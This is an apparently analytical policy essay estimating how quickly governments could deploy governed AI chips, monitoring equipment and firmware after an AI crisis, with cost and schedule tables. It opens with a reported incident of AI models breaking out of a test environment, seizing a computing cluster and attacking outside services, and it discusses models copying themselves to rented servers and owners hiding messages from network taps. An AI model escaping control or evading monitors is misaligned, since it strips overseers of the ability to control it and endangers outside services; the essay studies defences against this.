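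## A schedule for rushing governed accelerators after an AI crisis

In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A more harmful incident of that kind could persuade governments to demand governed accelerators at almost any price. Governments could get them by changing the software on existing chips, fitting equipment around those chips or ordering new chips.

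The schedules below count time from the go-ahead. Nobody has run such a programme, so every stage length is an estimate, based where possible on times that chip companies have achieved. In the normal versions, each stage finishes before the next begins. In the crash versions, stages overlap, money is plentiful and testing finds no serious fault.

### Software on existing chips

| Stage | Normal, months | Crash, months |
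|---|---|---|
| Agree what the software must report or block | 1–3 | 1 |
| Write the firmware | 4–9 | 2–3 |
| Attack it and correct it | 10–13 | 4–7 |
| Install it in known data centres | 14–19 | 4–7 |

The crash version takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 months, compared with 19. Much of the saving comes from installing the firmware while specialists are still attacking it to find flaws. This is a reasonable risk with software because engineers can correct many faults remotely in about a month. Four months for installation may be optimistic, since owners would have to interrupt work on their machines and some would resist. The firmware would also depend on security hardware that was not designed to withstand attacks by a government.

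### Equipment around existing chips

| Stage | Normal, months | Crash, months |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| Design and build prototypes | 5–14 | 3–6 |
| Attack and qualify them | 15–23 | 7–12 |
| Make and install the equipment | 24–35 | 10–17 |

The crash version starts production after the first three months of attacks, so it takes 2 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 17 months. Both versions fall within the one to three years that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips.

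Designers could finish prototypes in four months only by using parts that already exist. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system that engineers could, in principle, build from off-the-shelf components. The system would still need guards and inspectors to make sure workers wired the devices correctly.

One such device is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya) estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the facility's price. Taps on the optical links inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside.

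An edge tap can record everything that enters or leaves, but the owner might hide messages in the timing of the data or in its address labels, so inspectors would probably want taps inside too. The 17-month schedule covers only optical links. The short copper cables within racks are harder to tap, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture equipment to do it.

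The number of enclosures needed is another problem. The world's AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If these were all H100s, with eight to a server, they would need about 1.9 million enclosures, or more than 230,000 a month for eight months. The true number of servers was smaller, because a newer chip counts as several H100s, but capacity has grown a lot since then. By comparison, General Motors needed five months to build 30,000 ventilators. Month 17 is therefore plausible for the largest data centres but not for all of them.

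A treaty might take longer still, because some schemes require a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can re-run samples of each side's work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects such a system to be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says rivals might need years of collaboration before they trusted the hardware inside. In that case the schedule would depend on the trusted data centre rather than the monitoring equipment.

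### New chips

| Stage | Normal, months | Crash, months |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | 1–6 | 1–2 |
| Design the chip, up to tape-out | 7–27 | 3–11 |
| Make the first samples | 28–32 | 12–15 |
| Switch on and test the samples | 33–37 | 16, with attacks until 18 |
| Make the first production chips | 38–42 | 17–20 |
| Ramp up to the full rate | 43–48 | 21–24 |

The sums are:

*normal: 6 + 21 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 48 months*

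*crash: 2 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 24 months*

The crash version uses the nine-month design time of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the shortest usual times for wafer processing and packaging. Its nine months from tape-out to the first production chips is also ambitious, since OpenAI planned on about 14 months from tape-out to first deployment.

Managers could go further and start production wafers at tape-out, before anyone had seen a working sample. Production chips would then exist by month 15, but the attacks would not end until month 18, so buyers would get their first chips only two months sooner. If the attackers found a serious fault in month 18, the company would scrap seven months of wafers instead of two. Each wafer holds many processors, and because factory capacity is so scarce, other customers would go without the chips those wafers could have supplied.

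A respin would cause a much longer delay than any of these. Suppose the attackers find a fault in the circuits in month 18, and engineers take seven months to correct it and make new samples. Those samples arrive in month 25, ten months after the first, and every later stage is delayed by the same amount. The first good production chips arrive in month 30, and production reaches its full rate in month 34. At the normal pace, seven months of correction and five more of testing would delay the full rate from month 48 to month 60. A milder fault, like the one in Nvidia's Blackwell, might add about three months.

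| Route | Normal, months | Crash, months | Crash with one serious fault, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, installed in known data centres | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| Equipment, installed in the largest data centres | 35 | 17 | 23 |
| New chips, at the full production rate | 48 | 24 | 34 |

For equipment, the last column allows three months to correct the prototypes and three to attack them again.

Governments would need to supervise data centres while they waited for governed accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers protected whistleblowing and staff interviews relatively simple to introduce, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Physical inspection is also possible now, but it would be intrusive because, without better tools, inspectors might have to read a company's code.

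### Replacing the chips already in use

Even at full production, governed chips would at first provide little of the world's computing power. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate and nobody retires a chip, chips made in the last *t* years provide a share of 1 − 2.5^(−*t*) of all computing power, or 60 per cent after one year and 84 per cent after two. On the crash schedule, if every new chip is governed from month 24, governed chips provide 60 per cent of computing power by month 36 and 84 per cent by month 48. On the normal schedule, they reach the same shares in months 60 and 72.

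Recent measurements agree fairly well with the formula. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so about 62 per cent was less than a year old. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the stock tripled in 2025, which puts the share at 67 per cent. Sales also move quickly to new products. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's B300 already brought in most of the company's AI revenue in January 2026, while the H100, a 2023 chip, brought in less than a tenth.

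The assumption that every new chip is governed is more doubtful, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would all have to adopt the features. If only companies supplying 60 per cent of new computing power did so, the governed share would be 36 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after two.

Delay also makes the eventual task larger, because all the ungoverned chips built before the governed ones arrived would remain in use. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock of ungoverned computing power grows by about 8 per cent a month. By month 24 it would be more than six times as large as at the go-ahead, and a ten-month respin would more than double that.

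A crisis might stop this growth, because governments could limit chip sales or frightened investors could stop building data centres. Fewer ungoverned chips would then exist, but governed ones would also take over more slowly. After a period of steady 2.5-fold growth, the total stock equals about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. If annual sales stay at that level from the go-ahead onward, then:

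*governed share = t ÷ (ungoverned stock in years of sales + t)*

Two years of further ungoverned sales would raise that stock from 1.1 to 3.1 years' worth.

| After governed chips reach full production in month 24 | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Sales stay flat, and ungoverned chips remain on sale until month 24 | 24% | 39% | 49% |
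| Governments ban ungoverned sales at the go-ahead, and governed sales begin at the old rate | 48% | 65% | 73% |

A ban would leave far fewer old chips to deal with. It would also cost the industry two years of sales, which governments would accept only if they thought the danger was extreme.

Old chips fail too slowly to solve the problem. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 GPUs failed after about 2.8 years on average, which the model rounds to a loss of 0.3 of the stock a year. At that rate, 55 per cent of the old chips would still work after two years and 30 per cent after four. If sales were still growing 2.5-fold a year, accounting for these failures would raise the governed share after two years from 84 to 91 per cent.

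Titan's hardware is too old to be a good guide to today's chips, and many of the replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer than three years. Owners also have strong reasons to keep old equipment running. CNAS reports that H100s cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, and that Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot get enough new servers. If a crisis restricted the supply of new chips, old ones would become even more valuable.

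Governments could instead track down the old chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included this in Plan A, its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that inspectors would use customer records and the high power demand of large data centres to find an estimated 98.5 per cent of chips. They would then move the chips to sites that both countries could monitor with technology that would take one to two years to prepare.

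The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 would still be 225,000, enough for 45 clusters of 5,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a cluster of that size needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which a state could probably hide. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Even so, finding most of the old chips would do more in the first two years than any new design could.

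### How an AI crisis differs from the precedents

In the earlier emergencies, people quickly agreed on the basic need, even when they argued about details. A ventilator had to keep a patient breathing, whatever the illness. The requirements for a governed accelerator, however, depend on what went wrong. If a company trained a dangerous model, governments might want to limit training. If a finished model escaped and copied itself to rented servers, limiting training would not stop it, and governments would need to know which models were running.

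The requirement could also go out of date before the chips arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Over a 24-month crash programme, that would be a ninefold cut. Ansari notes that a developer can improve an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. This is another reason to keep the limit itself in software that governments can update.

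Rivals might still agree quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the international response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis. These examples show that fear can produce agreements, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly governments could settle a technical specification for equipment that did not yet exist.

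The main factories are in Taiwan, where a US priority rating has no force. The governed chip could instead be designed for the 4-nanometre process that TSMC already runs in Arizona. The chip would be slower, but the US government could direct the factory that makes it. The US would still need foreign help, though. CNAS notes that nearly every major AI chip also depends on TSMC's packaging technology, and memory comes mainly from three companies, two of them South Korean.

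The Taiwanese government and TSMC would also have to agree to switch production lines from ungoverned chips to governed ones, and customers who had already booked that capacity would probably object.

Rival governments would also have to trust the design, and rushing makes that harder. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that companies racing to release chips tend to compromise on security testing, and that a patient, open process would probably produce safer chips. They expect an international body to begin with a quick interim standard based on existing technology. For the longer term, governments could examine existing designs, create a new one together, or combine parts from each side.

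Combining security processors from both blocs might be the fastest way to a treaty because neither side would have to trust the other's work. Each bloc would build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's price. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure, which could perhaps have several layers made in different countries. Network taps are another shortcut because a chip owner can use a passive splitter to see every bit that a tap sends to the inspectors.

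A joint review could easily add six to twelve months to the crash schedule for new chips, though this is only an estimate. The review would also have to cover the factory, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concluded that no available method of checking production was sufficient alone.

Finally, many buyers would not want governed chips. Soldiers asked for mine-resistant vehicles, but a cloud company gains little from a chip that can report on it or stop working, and it might rush to buy ungoverned chips before a ban took effect. Countries that import chips would be even more suspicious, because Ansari notes that a remote switch would give a few chip-producing states great power over them. Governments would probably have to require the features, whereas in most of the precedents they only had to pay.

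But some sellers might welcome them. Baker and colleagues suggest that American companies could sell to more countries if officials could check how customers used exported chips.

### How much AI could help

AI could shorten the crash schedule for new chips mainly by speeding up design. If it cut the nine months to three, production would reach its full rate in month 18 instead of month 24. If AI finished the design instantly, the remaining stages would still take:

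*2 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 15 months*

The first production chips would arrive in month 11. AI might also shorten specification and testing, but each of the two passes through the factory would still take about four months.

AI could save more time by catching mistakes than by speeding up design. If it found a serious fault in simulation, before tape-out, it would avoid a ten-month respin, which is longer than the entire design stage. But AI could also help attackers find weaknesses in the finished chip, so the gain is uncertain.

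After an AI crisis, officials might reasonably hesitate to let AI design the hardware meant to control it, especially if a model had recently escaped from its developer. Human engineers could review the design, but checking every circuit by hand would use up much of the time AI had saved.

Computer-checked proofs offer a partial solution. A proof that a circuit follows its specification is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it. Aarne and Petrie consider software and a processor's logical design well suited to such proofs, but not physical defences such as the enclosure. A proof cannot show that the specification covers every danger or that the factory made the chip as designed. Governments could therefore use AI-written logic that comes with proofs and leave the physical parts to experienced engineers.

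### What to prepare

Some of the work in these schedules does not depend on the details of the crisis, so governments could do it beforehand. The table compares four such preparations. The first three shorten the 17-month equipment schedule, and the fourth, dormant circuits, shortens the schedule for new chips. All the figures are rough estimates.

| Preparation | Cost | Months saved | Months saved per $10 million |
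|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed specification | $5 million | 2 | 4 |
| Tested prototypes | $60 million | 7 | 1.2 |
| Trial order of 100 servers | $30 million | 2 | 0.7 |
| Dormant circuits in every new chip for two years | $3.5 billion | 41 | 0.1 |

An agreed specification saves the most time relative to the effort, because it needs only about 20 specialists for a year. It would probably save more than the estimated two months, since a finished document could also shorten the argument before the go-ahead, which lasted 21 months for mine-resistant vehicles. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to begin preparing verification measures.

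Prototypes cost more because developers need AI hardware to test and break. IFP estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It proposes a competition in which teams with their own small clusters make mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching others. The competition could reveal weaknesses that ordinary testing would miss, and would save the four months of design and the first three months of attacks.

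A trial order would serve the same purpose as the educational orders of the 1930s. Manufacturers would learn how to build and install governed servers before anyone needed them in bulk. An order of 100 servers, enough for a small pilot data centre, would cost about $30 million at roughly $300,000 each.

Together, these three preparations would cut the equipment schedule from 17 months to 6 and cost about $95 million. Five large American technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, which averages out to $95 million in a little over an hour.

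Dormant circuits are security features that manufacturers build into ordinary chips but leave switched off. They could save far more time because governments would not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. If manufacturers had included them for two years before a crisis, chips with these circuits would already provide about 84 per cent of computing power, and a software update could switch the circuits on by month 7. Without them, governed chips would not reach that share until month 48 of the crash schedule.

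The cost estimate assumes that accelerators account for half of the $700 billion and that the circuits add 0.5 per cent to their price, which comes to $1.75 billion a year. This is probably too high, because the circuits would add about 0.5 per cent to the area of the processor, which is only one of several expensive parts. Timing is a larger difficulty than cost, because work would need to start years before the crisis for engineers to design the circuits and try to break them before manufacturers include them.

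The table omits two cheaper measures because the time they would save is hard to estimate. A register of large data centres and their chips would shorten the search for old hardware. Training more specialists would help every route, since by IFP's optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. A crash programme could recruit chip designers and security experts from other work, but they would need time to learn, and the people best able to teach them would be the busiest.

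### The case for waiting

The best argument against spending early is that governments might prepare for the wrong crisis, and a prototype built in 2027 could be obsolete by 2030. Equipment that counts training operations would help little if the main danger came from running small models, or from training spread across many ordinary computers. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

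The crisis might also never happen. The cost of each month that a preparation can be expected to save is:

*cost ÷ (chance that governments use it × months saved)*

If governments had only a 5 per cent chance of needing these tools before they became obsolete, the three cheaper preparations would cost about $170 million for each expected month saved, and dormant circuits about $1.7 billion. The $170 million is easy to justify if the crisis could be as harmful as a pandemic, but the $1.7 billion is harder to justify, particularly because the 5 per cent is only an illustration.

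Waiting has other advantages. Chip companies are improving their own security features for commercial reasons, so governments might later get some of the work for free. Early equipment could give officials false confidence. A government might also use the tools to watch or punish legitimate users, or large companies might use them to keep out smaller rivals. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls encourage a rival to develop its own chips faster, and visible plans for a remote switch could have the same effect.

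These objections are strongest against dormant circuits that can shut a chip down. Such circuits would be in millions of machines for years before anyone needed them, and anyone who stole the keys might be able to stop whole data centres. Circuits that only reported a chip's use would be safer but could not enforce a limit.

The objections are much weaker against specifications, prototypes and trained staff. IFP argues that early measures should have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risks prove small. Tested monitoring equipment could meet that standard by helping officials enforce export controls and AI companies check each other's security commitments. Even a team whose first prototype failed would probably finish the next one sooner.
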